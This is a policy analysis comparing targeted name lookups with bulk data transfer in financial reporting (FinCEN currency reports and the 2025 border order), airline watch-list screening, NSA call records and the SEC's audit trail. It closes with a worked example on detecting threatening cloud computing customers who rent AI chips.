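Between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, institutions filed 167 million currency reports, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Older reports have had more time to become useful, but agencies had opened only 7.6% of those filed in 2014 by the end of 2023. These percentages exclude the use of data that some agencies download into their own systems. GAO combined the two routes only for 2023, when agencies opened about 4 million of the 167 million reports, or less than 3%. The share opened by either route over the whole decade is therefore higher than 5.4%, but nothing suggests that it is close to half.

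The number of reports opened is also a poor measure of use. The IRS-CI system records an access whenever an investigator loads a page that draws on a report, whether or not the investigator reads that part, and a user of the portal can download 5,000 reports at once. But the portal's list of search results shows some of the reports' contents, and an investigator who reads only the list leaves no record. In 2023, agencies opened 52% of reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all currency reports, probably because reports with more names match more searches. Some investigators complained to GAO that these reports are hard to interpret and produce false matches.

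An unopened report may still prove useful, because nobody can know in advance which customer will later become a suspect, and the record is already there when a name comes up. Investigators usually search the reports for a person's name, date of birth or other identifying details, and most of the agencies that GAO interviewed search all the types of report at once. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. Officials therefore largely use the bulk collection for named lookups, which they run on their own copy of the data without asking a bank or waiting up to two weeks for a reply.

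GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database and asked what they could have used instead if currency reports had not been available between 2021 and early 2024. Sixty percent replied.

| Alternative source | Could have used it | Could have used it with similar efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | 91% | 51% |
| Suspicious activity reports (other than structuring) | 90% | 64% |
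| Section 314(a) lookups | 66% | 25% |
| Tax records | 63% | 26% |

These answers are opinions about a hypothetical situation, and agencies have little reason to admit they could do without data they get for free. Even so, most thought they could have managed without it. The answers about section 314(a) are the closest thing to a direct comparison of lookups and bulk collection by people who use both. Two-thirds said they could have used lookups instead, but only a quarter expected lookups to work about as efficiently.

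### Cases that began with a report

Almost any figure for "use" combines reports that lead investigators to somebody they had never heard of with reports that add detail to an open case. Only the first kind helps against unknown threats, and it is much less common.

IRS-CI publishes the clearest breakdown. Of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6% had at least one report on the main subject, but only 11.7% originated from a report. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3% of that smaller group and currency reports, which are routine records of cash, for 9.2%. So about one investigation in ten began with a suspicious activity report and about one in a hundred with a currency report. Since there were also more than four currency reports for every suspicious activity report, a single suspicious activity report was over 40 times as likely as a currency report to start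 a tax investigation.

GAO's figures for earlier years are consistent with this. From 2020 to 2022, an average of 35 IRS-CI cases a year began with a currency report. Institutions filed roughly 18 million such reports a year, so about one report in every half-million led to a new case. The yield across all agencies must be higher, because IRS-CI is only one agency and few others count such cases. An estimated 67% of agencies told GAO they at least occasionally used currency reports to identify the need for a new investigation.

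A report that originated a case did not necessarily identify someone previously unknown, since another agency may already have been watching the same person. A report filed on a known suspect can also reveal an accomplice whom nobody had noticed, which an investigator would record as progress in an existing case. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 90% found that the data helped to identify new leads and 91% that it revealed previously unknown information. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of these results, and GAO has found FinCEN's earlier surveys unreliable.

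The larger figures need even more caution. Tax investigators often deal with businesses that handle cash, and currency reports named nearly 11 million business customers in fiscal year 2023 alone, so many suspects would have had a report on file whether or not it was useful. Judging whether the reports helped would require knowing how many similar taxpayers who were never under investigation also had them. The FBI linked reports to 47.6% of its active cases in a programme against organised drug crime, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism, but these figures have the same weakness. FinCEN also notes a 98% conviction rate in IRS-CI cases where the main subject had a report, but gives no rate for cases without one.

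None of these statistics shows how many of the same offenders investigators would have found without the reports. The statistics could overstate or understate the reports' value. A case that began with a report might otherwise have begun a month later with a tip from a former employee. But the reporting rules may also have deterred some launderers, or pushed them into methods that exposed them, and no count of opened reports would include those people. When GAO examined the programme, FinCEN had set no performance goals specific to currency reports, and only 13% of agencies said they tracked their use of the reports.

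The better yield of reports based on suspicion is encouraging for cloud computing only if providers can see something suspicious. Pellworth's provider, unlike a bank, which sees the payments themselves, sees only a large order, a cover story and a bill paid on time. It might therefore never file a report that depended on its judgement.

### The southwest border order

In March 2025 FinCEN tried to collect far more reports near the Mexican border. It ordered money services businesses, which cash cheques, change currency and send money abroad, to report cash transactions between $200 and $10,000 at locations in 30 ZIP codes. These covered parts of two counties in California and five in Texas, and had more than a million residents. Banks in the same area still had to report only cash transactions above $10,000. According to an internal memorandum, FinCEN chose $200 because it would take in nearly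 all the payments that drug cartels might split up to escape reporting and leave out only trivial amounts.

The order took effect on 14 April 2025, and businesses in both states sued. U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025) records what five of them expected to file:

| Currency reports a month before the order | Expected under the order |
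|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 830 |
| 9 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 3,288 |
| 31 | 7,276 |
| 5 | 6,000 |

These are the plaintiffs' estimates, but the workload would be heavy even on the government's assumptions. At FinCEN's figure of 24 minutes per report, 6,000 reports a month would take 2,400 hours, the work of about 15 full-time employees. At eight minutes per report, the work would still require five employees.

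Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego, gave the most detailed account of the burden. It usually had one person on duty and had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), the shop estimated that the order required reports on at least 99% of its transactions, and that these would take 14 to 17 hours a day. At the 25 minutes it allowed for each report, its usual monthly business would require more than 30 hours a day, so the estimate may already allow for lost customers. In the one week the order applied, the shop lost 50 to 60% of the customers to whom the owner explained it. Some feared that giving their details would put them on a list of criminals.

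Some of those customers said they would go to businesses outside the listed ZIP codes, and a competitor was a five-minute drive away. A cartel's couriers could do the same. When the Treasury wrote the rules for such orders in 1989, it planned to keep the orders confidential because criminals who learned of one would move to another branch. FinCEN, however, published the 2025 order in the Federal Register.

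There is also no evidence that the extra reports found anyone. At a hearing in Texas in May 2025, the government conceded that it had no real information on whether FinCEN could act on the new reports, or whether they had produced anything usable about cartels. The order had begun only four weeks earlier, too recently to expect arrests. Because it covered only some ZIP codes, comparing the cases that came out of covered areas with those from similar areas nearby might later have provided a rough test. Customers crossing the boundaries would have made the result less clear, but it would still have been better evidence than most of what exists on the ordinary currency report.

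The Texas court blocked the order for the businesses in its case, and a California court blocked it throughout the federal district that includes San Diego. The Texas judge found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had upheld the $10,000 rule in 1974 partly because it covered only "abnormally large transactions", but the judge thought a $200 threshold covered most ordinary ones.

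On 13 July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the California injunction 2–1, on narrower grounds. The law allowed FinCEN to issue such demands by "order", which the court took to mean a decision about particular businesses. The court said a demand on every money services business in 30 ZIP codes was probably a general rule, so FinCEN should have invited public comment first. FinCEN had also failed to consider the cost of compliance. The court did not decide the Fourth Amendment question, and the dissenting judge thought the shop had not proved irreparable harm. All these rulings are preliminary.

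The court contrasted the order with one from 1991 that had a threshold of only $100 but applied to a single money transmitter in Houston, after an informant had provided evidence of wrongdoing there. A very low threshold is evidently easier to defend when officials can explain why they chose the business.

FinCEN has since narrowed the collection but not ended it. In September 2025 it raised the threshold to $1,000, saying this would reduce the burden on legitimate businesses (FinCEN, 2025), but it also extended the order to Arizona. It added parts of New Mexico in March 2026. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It covers five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico, gives businesses 30 days to file each report, and exempts businesses protected by an injunction.

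California and Arizona, both within the Ninth Circuit, are no longer on the list. The Texas injunctions protect only the businesses that sued, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had not ruled by early September, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The new order again states that the reports are necessary to combat the cartels but, more than 16 months after collection began, does not give the number of reports received or investigations they started.

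## Three programmes that switched between lookup and bulk transfer

FinCEN's named lookups and the banks' routine reports have run side by side for more than twenty years, so they give no direct evidence of what happens when a government replaces one method with the other. Three other American programmes did switch, two towards bulk transfer and one away from it.

| Programme | Earlier method | Later method | When |
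|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | Airlines searched their own bookings for names on a government list | Airlines send every passenger's details to the government, which does the searching | 2009–2010 |
| Telephone records | Certain phone companies gave the government nearly all their call records | Companies supplied only records linked to particular numbers | 2015 |
| Securities trading | Regulators asked brokers for particular trading records | Exchanges and brokers report every order to a central database | 2012–2024 |

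None of these switches was a controlled experiment. In the same years, terrorist lists grew, people changed how they communicated and share trading multiplied, which also affected the results.

### Airline passengers

American airlines began comparing passengers' names with government terrorist lists in the early 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied two lists. Airlines had to refuse anyone on the No Fly List, and people on the Selectee List had to undergo a more thorough search. Airlines downloaded the lists from a secure website and compared them with their bookings in the 24 hours before a flight. This was a named lookup, but the airline had to act on a match as well as report it.

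Name matching was the weak point. Someone listed as John Robert Smith might book as J.R. Smith, and a search for the exact name would miss him. TSA told airlines to look for similar names, but until April 2008 it did not specify which variations to try. For *Aviation Security* (2008), GAO interviewed 14 domestic airlines that together carried about 70% of domestic passengers in 2005. All of them searched for exact matches, but not all tried variations, and some tried more than others. One airline could therefore stop a passenger whom another would let on board.

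Airlines also had a commercial reason not to search too carefully, since doing so would have inconvenienced more of their customers. Ten of the 14 said that trying more variations produced more possible matches, and 12 said that large numbers of possible matches lengthened the queues at ticket counters, where staff had to check each traveller's identity document.

TSA knew of several people on the No Fly List who boarded international flights between 2005 and 2007 because an airline had failed to match them to the list. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found most of these mistakes when it ran its own check on international passengers after the airlines had finished. Some aircraft had to divert. Domestic flights had no second check, so nobody knew how often airlines missed someone on those flights.

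TSA's inspectors had noticed little of this. In fiscal year 2007 they carried out 1,145 inspections of airlines' list checks and found compliance in 99% of them, but they noted a test of name matching in only 61 of the inspection records. When TSA tested similar names in January 2008, it found deficiencies. FinCEN's lookups have the same weakness in principle, because a bank that doesn't reply may have no match or may have searched carelessly. Officials running a cloud scheme could open test accounts and then send out the names to see which providers find them. Matching might also be harder than it was for airlines, because the name of a Chinese company such as Pellworth's parent can be spelled several ways in Latin letters.

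In December 2004 Congress ordered the government to take over the matching, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended. One reason was that airlines searched the list unevenly. Another was that giving the list to dozens of airlines made a leak more likely, a risk that FinCEN's lists also carry. The third was the treatment of travellers who shared a name with a suspect. Officials kept a list of people they had cleared, but each airline had to apply it separately.

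The change took more than seven years. TSA began work in March 2003, cancelled its first system because of development problems and privacy concerns, and suspended the second, Secure Flight, for most of a year to reassess it. Secure Flight began operating in January 2009 and covered all the airlines by November 2010.

TSA's 2008 rule, *Secure Flight Program*, requires every passenger to give a full name, date of birth and gender. Airlines send these to TSA about 72 hours before departure, along with the itinerary and any passport details they hold. For later bookings, they send the information as soon as they have it. TSA's system compares each passenger with the watch lists, analysts examine possible matches, and the airline cannot issue a boarding pass until TSA replies. For bookings and changes in the last 24 hours, TSA set itself a four-second limit for the automated answer, whereas investigators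 who use FinCEN's lookups wait days or weeks.

According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), an audit of the programme's privacy safeguards, the system checks about 2 million passengers a day. Nearly all of them are people whom no agency suspects of anything. How long TSA keeps their data depends on the result:

- seven days after the journey, if the automated check clears the passenger
- seven years, if the passenger is a possible match
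- 99 years, if TSA confirms the match.

On these figures TSA would hold the details of roughly 20 million cleared passengers at any time, each for a week or two. The seven-year period is harder on travellers, because it applies to people who merely resemble a suspect. TSA says it keeps these records that long because anyone who wants to sue the government has six years to do so and may need them. GAO found that TSA documented its scheduled deletions but had not built its planned system for tracking privacy decisions more generally.

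Secure Flight made TSA less likely to mistake an innocent traveller for a suspect, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012). It is less clear how much bulk transfer contributed, because dates of birth and gender became compulsory at the same time as the government took over the matching, and airlines with those details would have made fewer mistakes too. After a man tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009, agencies also added so many names to the lists that the number of American citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled. TSA then stopped or searched more people, but some of that increase would have happened even if airlines had still done the matching.

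There is less evidence on the opposite error, letting a listed person through. A companion audit with the same title, GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), found that TSA had no measure of how often the system matched people wrongly and no reliable record of the known cases. At the auditors' request, TSA compiled a list of passengers on two high-risk lists whom the system had missed between November 2010 and July 2013. Moving the search to one place made its quality consistent, but nobody outside the government can say how good it is because the public version of the audit withholds details of how well the system identified people. A traveller could also defeat the system with a false name and a matching forged document.

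TSA estimated in 2008 that the programme would cost $289 million to $382 million a year over its first decade, before discounting, or 40 to 52 cents per passenger at 2 million passengers a day. The government would pay $137 million to $168 million of this and airlines $47 million to $79 million. Most of the rest was the value of the extra time passengers would spend booking. The TSA units that ran Secure Flight received about $93 million in fiscal year 2014, less than the forecast. TSA could not work out how much airlines saved by giving up their own matching, so the net cost of the switch is unknown.

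Secure Flight soon did more than TSA had described in 2008, when the agency said the system was strictly limited to matching passengers against watch lists. TSA said it would normally use only the No Fly and Selectee lists, and would reserve wider databases for special circumstances such as a threat to a particular route. Neither list would have stopped Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, the attempted bomber of December 2009, because agencies had information about him but had not put him on the watch list.

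In April 2010 TSA began using intelligence to write rules that describe travellers who might be dangerous. CBP applies the rules to the fuller data it holds on international passengers, and anyone who fits them gets a more thorough search at the airport. The government is thus searching by description in data it already has. A year later TSA started matching all passengers against a longer list of known or suspected terrorists. By October 2013 it was scoring every passenger who matched no list to decide who could have quicker screening. TSA's lawyers considered the rules-based lists consistent with the 2008 rule, and three offices of its parent department review the rules every quarter.

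TSA already received the passenger data every day, so it could make these changes without asking dozens of airlines to redesign their searches. That made it easier to look for unknown threats. It also means that an assurance about what bulk data will be used for, for instance in a cloud programme, may not last long unless Congress writes it into law.

Travellers can ask the Department of Homeland Security to correct a mistake. If officials agree that TSA confused someone with a person on the watch list, that traveller passes nearly every later check. Appeals took an average of 276 days in the 49 closed cases from fiscal years 2011 to 2013. The process cannot help travellers whom TSA wrongly matches to a rules-based list, though TSA told the auditors that its procedures limit the effect on them.

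### Telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) switched from bulk transfer to a more targeted method. Both programmes collected call detail records, which show the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of a call, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body, reviewed the bulk programme in 2014 and its replacement in 2020.

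From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed NSA to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. NSA kept the records in its own database and searched for numbers it reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism, and for numbers in contact with them. NSA approved only about 300 search terms in 2012. Like the users of currency reports, it ran targeted lookups on records it already held in bulk.

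The Board's majority found in 2014 that the programme had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* notes that the Board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value. A presidential review group had similarly concluded in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the programme.

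NSA had also broken the court's rules. In early 2009 it admitted that it had been comparing incoming records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Bulk transfer made this kind of error easy, because NSA's staff could run an improper search without any phone company knowing.

The programme ended for legal and political reasons. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. In 2014 the Board concluded that the law NSA relied on did not authorise it (PCLOB recounts the history), and a federal appeals court agreed in May 2015. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act that June, and bulk collection of call records stopped at the end of November.

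Under the new Act, the phone companies kept their records. NSA needed a court order for each "specific selection term", usually a phone number with a suspected link to international terrorism. Companies then supplied that number's call records and those of every number it had been in contact with. An order could run for 180 days and cover new calls as people made them.

Most of the volume came from the second step. If a suspect's phone has been in contact with 100 others, and each of those makes or receives ten calls a day, the 100 phones produce 180,000 records over 180 days. If the suspect also rang a company switchboard that handles 10,000 calls a day, that number adds 1.8 million. The real totals, from the annual transparency reports of the Director of National Intelligence, were much larger.

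| Year | Targets | Call records received | Average per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

These figures count a call each time a company reported it, so the number of separate calls was lower. The volume was also a small part of what NSA had collected before 2015. Still, a system that began with 11 targets brought in hundreds of millions of records in a year, most of them presumably about people with no connection to terrorism.

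A cloud lookup could grow in the same way. If officials asked for records on Pellworth's parent company and every customer that shared an IP address, payment card or director with it, the replies might cover thousands of uninvolved companies. FinCEN's lookups avoid this because banks only confirm a match.

The number of searches grew as well. In its 2020 report, PCLOB contrasts the 300 or so terms that NSA approved in 2012 with 164,682 search terms concerning Americans in one later year. The two counts probably don't measure the same thing, since the earlier one covers approved starting points for tracing a suspect's contacts. Board members suggested that the increase came partly from a rule change that ended the need for analysts to get approval before each search.

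Data errors caused more trouble. Phone companies make these records for their own business, and NSA found them hard to use for intelligence. In 2018 NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the Act since 2015. Some companies had sent data that NSA had no authority to receive, and it could not reliably separate that data from the rest. PCLOB credits NSA with working hard to diagnose and correct such problems, but says that they came back. Under the bulk programme NSA had misused data it was allowed to hold, whereas now the companies were sending it the wrong data. A cloud provider answering a complicated request from billing records could make a similar mistake.

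NSA suspended collection in early 2019. According to PCLOB, the agency said it had weighed the programme's intelligence value against the cost and the problems with data and compliance. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that NSA had also taken the collection equipment out of service by the end of the Board's review. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

In three years the system had cost more than $100 million and contributed to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million per report. According to PCLOB, only two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not have from elsewhere. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that in one case the FBI looked into a person and decided to take no further action. In the other, it learned something new about a phone number that the authorities already knew and opened a foreign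 intelligence investigation.

This is a poor result, but it is weak evidence that targeted requests work worse than bulk collection. Board members attributed it partly to changes in technology since the original programme began, before the smartphone. Those changes would presumably have made a full copy of the nation's call records less useful too. Computing is different in this respect, because nobody can train a large model on rented chips without the provider metering them.

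### Securities trading

For several decades, American regulators investigated suspicious share trading by sending brokers a questionnaire. The forms were printed on blue paper, and the industry still calls the requests "blue sheets", although the system has been electronic since the late 1980s. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists what a broker must return: the security, date, price and quantity of each trade, and the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. A request usually specifies a security and a range of dates, so it is closer to a search by description than to a lookup by name. For example, an investigator who wants to know who bought a company's shares just before a takeover has no names to start with.

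Blue sheets cover only completed trades, but some forms of market manipulation depend on orders that the trader never means to complete. In "spoofing", for instance, a trader places large orders to move the price and then cancels them. Exchanges had their own records of orders, but combining them was slow and prone to error, partly because different systems identified the same order differently.

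The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how serious the problem of scattered trading records was. Share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator did not publish their full account until 30 September, nearly five months later. Analysis would have taken some of that time however good the data were, but regulators first had to collect and reconcile records from many sources. On 26 May, the SEC proposed a single database of all orders. It adopted the rule in July 2012.

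The resulting system is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers report each order that a customer places for American shares or listed options. They also report whenever anyone passes on, changes, cancels or carries out the order. Software links these reports into a history of each order. The SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal. Building it cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

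The consolidated audit trail has also cost far more to run than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. Much of the excess comes from the growth of trading. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts, which shorten how long the system keeps data and reduce its processing (XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026)).

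A cloud programme would need far less data than this. If providers reported each large customer once a month, the data for the whole country might fit on a laptop. The CAT's budget is therefore a bad guide to the likely cost, though its history is a reason to be wary of early estimates.

The original plan would also have put the identity of every investor in the database. The SEC dropped this in stages. In March 2020 it allowed the exchanges to leave out individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans. A third order, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), made these exemptions part of the plan on 13 January 2026. It also extended the change to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete details they had already collected.

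The CAT now identifies each customer by a code instead of a name. A regulator with a specific reason can follow one code across different brokers and exchanges and see, for example, that the same unnamed person placed orders through three firms. To learn who that person is, the regulator must ask a broker, usually through the blue-sheet system. The CAT was partly meant to replace that system, but removing the names has made regulators more dependent on it.

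This arrangement combines bulk transfer of trading activity with requests for names only when something looks wrong. It protects investors better than the original plan, but not completely. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, a statement by the brokers' trade association, welcomes the removal of personal details but argues that the order histories remain very attractive to hackers. SIFMA's members help pay for the system, so they have a financial interest in shrinking it. But the point is reasonable, because someone who stole the data could study a large fund's trading strategy without knowing the fund's name.

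Who should pay is still in dispute. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association sued over the funding plan, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The court put its decision on hold while the SEC did a new economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC issued a new funding order on 16 March 2026, and the American Securities Association challenged it in the same court within days. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the system at all. In February 2026 the judge agreed to keep that case on hold until 15 July.

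The SEC has since begun to reconsider the whole system. In a concept release, it asks for comments on the CAT's purpose, scope, cost, security and effect on civil liberties, and on what should happen to the blue sheets, but does not propose a particular change. The best test of the CAT would be how quickly regulators could use it to explain another sudden crash, compared with the five months they needed in 2010.

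### Why the results differ

Bulk transfer helped most in aviation, where it made the searches consistent and probably reduced false matches. It gave securities regulators a view of the market that they could not have assembled by asking one broker at a time, but it cost several times what was expected. Bulk transfer of telephone records achieved very little, as did the targeted system that replaced it.

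The three programmes had different tasks. Airlines need an answer about every passenger before every flight, so someone has to check everybody under either method, and the only choice is who does it. To reconstruct a market crash, regulators need all the orders in sequence and cannot know beforehand which ones will matter. The NSA wanted the contacts of a few hundred suspects, which did not require a copy of everyone's records as long as the phone companies could search their own accurately.

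Looking for a known company among cloud customers is most like the NSA's task, and there are far fewer providers to ask than there were airlines. Totalling a customer's computing across several providers is more like securities regulation. If Pellworth split its 2,000 chips among four providers, each would see an ordinary order for 500, and only someone with data from all four could see the total. A named lookup could also find all four accounts, but only if the agency already knew the company's name.

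In all three programmes, the quality of the records affected the results at least as much as the method did. Secure Flight benefited from having every passenger's date of birth, while the NSA had to discard three years of records because it could not trust them. Neither method guaranteed privacy. Lookups after the USA FREEDOM Act brought in hundreds of millions of records, while Secure Flight receives data on everyone who flies but deletes most of it within days. For an uninvolved customer, the rules on what a reply contains and how long officials keep it may matter more than whether the programme uses lookups or bulk transfer.

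The speed of each change depended on how many new systems it needed. NSA switched within six months of the new law because the phone companies already had the records. Secure Flight took nearly eight years and the CAT took fourteen. A government that chose bulk transfer for cloud computing could probably move faster than Secure Flight or the CAT did, since it would deal with a few large providers and a small amount of data. The CAT's codes, which identify investors without naming them, would be harder to copy. They work across brokers because brokers hold a taxpayer number for each American investor, and the system can derive the same code from that number every time. Cloud providers have no such number for a customer registered in Singapore, and a company that opened four accounts under four names would receive four different codes.

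## Which cloud customers each method would find, and how soon

No government has run either method on cloud customers, so any estimate of how many threats each would find depends on assumed numbers. A short calculation can show which of those numbers matter most. The assumptions can then be roughly checked against several cases reported in 2026, in which Chinese AI companies rented chips abroad or used American AI models through false accounts.

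### A worked example

A named lookup finds a threat only if an agency already has the name, the customer's record matches it, and the scheme covers the provider. The expected number of threats found is therefore:

all threats × share known by name × chance of a match × share of the market covered

Bulk transfer needs no name, but it does need a detection rule. This is a test that software applies to every record, such as heavy chip use combined with payment from an embargoed country. The software flags the customers who fit, and analysts review as many flags as they have time for. The expected number is:

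all threats × share of the market covered × chance the rule flags a threat × chance someone reviews the flag

Every figure in this example is an assumption:

- Cloud providers have 200,000 business customers, of whom 100 are real threats.
- Agencies know 20 of the 100 by name.
- The scheme covers providers serving 90% of customers, and 90% of the threats.
- A known threat's record matches its name 60% of the time, and software produces one false match per 100,000 comparisons.
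- The detection rule flags 50% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.
- Analysts can review 300 flags a month.

The lookup finds 100 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 10.8 threats, or about 11. Providers compare 20 names with 180,000 customers, and these 3.6 million comparisons produce 36 false matches. Officials receive about 47 matches in total, of which nearly one in four is real.

Under bulk transfer, the rule flags 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 threats. It also flags 1% of the 179,910 harmless customers in the data, or about 1,799. Of these roughly 1,844 flags, only about one in 41 is a real threat. If analysts review 300 flags at random, they find 300 × 45 ÷ 1,844, or about 7 threats. To match the lookup's 10.8 threats, they would have to review 10.8 × 1,844 ÷ 45, or about 443 flags.

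The flags include about four times as many threats as the lookup finds, but a month's work on the flags uncovers fewer, because threats are so rare that most flags are wrong. When only one customer in 2,000 is dangerous, a rule that wrongly flags about 1% of harmless customers produces 40 wrong flags for every right one.

All 11 threats the lookup finds were already on an agency's list. Analysts find seven threats in the bulk data, and about six of them are people or companies no agency had heard of, if the rule works equally well on known and unknown threats.

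A government with the bulk data could also search it for its 20 names, as American investigators do with currency reports. Together, the name search and the 300 reviews would find about 17 threats, counting only once the one that both would find. Bulk transfer can therefore always detect at least as many threats as a lookup if it covers the same providers and holds the same details. The lookup's advantage is that it finds its 11 threats without giving the government records on 180,000 customers.

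### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen flags that analysts must review to find as many threats as the lookup does.

| Assumption changed | Lookup finds | 300 reviews find | Reviews needed to equal the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 7.3 | 443 |
| Agencies know 5% of threats | 2.7 | 7.3 | 111 |
| Agencies know 10% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 221 |
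| Agencies know 40% | 21.6 | 7.3 | 885 |
| Agencies know 80% | 43.2 | 7.3 | 1,770 |
| Known names match 20% of the time | 3.6 | 7.3 | 148 |
| Rule wrongly flags 0.1% | 10.8 | 45 | 54 |
| Rule wrongly flags 5% | 10.8 | 1.5 | 2,170 |
| Half of all threats use providers outside the scheme | 6.0 | 4.1 | 438 |

With 300 reviews, the two methods find the same number of threats when agencies know the names of about 14% of them. When agencies know more than 83%, the lookup finds more even if analysts review every flag, because the rule never flags half of the threats. Nobody knows the real share for cloud computing, and it can't be calculated from a count of known threats because the number of unnoticed threats is also unknown.

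The rate of wrong flags affects bulk transfer most. At 0.1%, there are 225 flags, so analysts can review every one and find all 45 threats. At 5%, there are about 9,000, and analysts find one or two threats in a month. The order of review also matters. If analysts start with the most suspicious flags, a modest improvement over random selection would be enough to match the lookup with 300 reviews. The share of real threats in the batch would have to rise from 2.4% to 3.6%.

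A 1% error rate may be too pessimistic for very large orders, since few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips at once. But a rule based on size alone would also flag many ordinary businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November export rule, exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A file of chip-hours would not show which customers were running these systems. Providers generally cannot see what their customers run, so neither they nor the government could easily write a rule that distinguishes a shopping site from a company training a dangerous AI model.

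The 60% chance of a match looks too high for anyone trying to hide. The US-China Business Council, whose members include cloud providers, opposed much of the 2024 draft rule. Its response, *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security*, argued that malicious actors can supply valid company and identity details. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that identity checks on foreigners could push bad actors to use American front people or invented American identities. The Institute thought the checks would be only "a mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors". Both groups preferred other measures against abuse, and neither gave figures, but the evasion they describe is plausible. At a 20% match chance, the lookup finds fewer than four of the 20 known threats.

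Some names fail to match even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, the AI company StepFun's full name is Shanghai Jieyue Xingchen Intelligence Technology, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Software searching for "StepFun" would miss an account under the full name. An agency could avoid that by sending every known version of a name, along with the names of subsidiaries and directors. Each added name would make a real match more likely, but would also add 1.8 false matches at the assumed rate.

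False customer details also weaken bulk transfer, though less directly. A rule that flags payments from China misses a customer if somebody in Singapore pays the bill. Customers who hide their names well probably also know how to look ordinary, so the rule may catch fewer than 50% of the threats that matter most. The calculation treats these chances as independent, which makes its estimates for both methods too high.

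It also assumes that an analyst who opens a file will recognise a threat, which is less certain with bulk transfer. A lookup match comes with the evidence that made the agency suspicious, whereas an analyst reviewing a flag on Pellworth would have only a company name, a bill for 2,000 chips and a claim that the work was drug discovery.

Finally, analysts have to review the flags, and in the example they review 16% of them in a month. American agencies opened about 5.4% of the currency reports from a ten-year period through FinCEN's portal. If analysts reviewed that share of the flags, they would look at 100 and find two or three threats. This comparison is harsh because most currency reports record ordinary cash deposits that no rule has flagged as suspicious.

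### How much computing fits into the delay

A FinCEN lookup can take 28 days from the agency's request to the deadline for replies. This delay may matter little for a bank account, since the records will still be there, but a customer renting chips gets more computing done with every hour that passes.

The November 2026 export threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance gives a convenient size of customer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 758 such chips. Chips never run at full speed for long during training, so assume 400 trillion useful operations a second from each:

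758 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 28 × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is about an eighth of what Pellworth needed for its whole job. With 2,000 chips, Pellworth would finish nearly a third of its ninety-day job before the deadline for replies.

The cycle often takes less than 28 days. A request that reaches FinCEN midway between postings waits one week, and FinCEN passes on matches every night, so the first reply could arrive on about the eighth day. By then, 758 chips would have performed about 2 × 10²³ operations.

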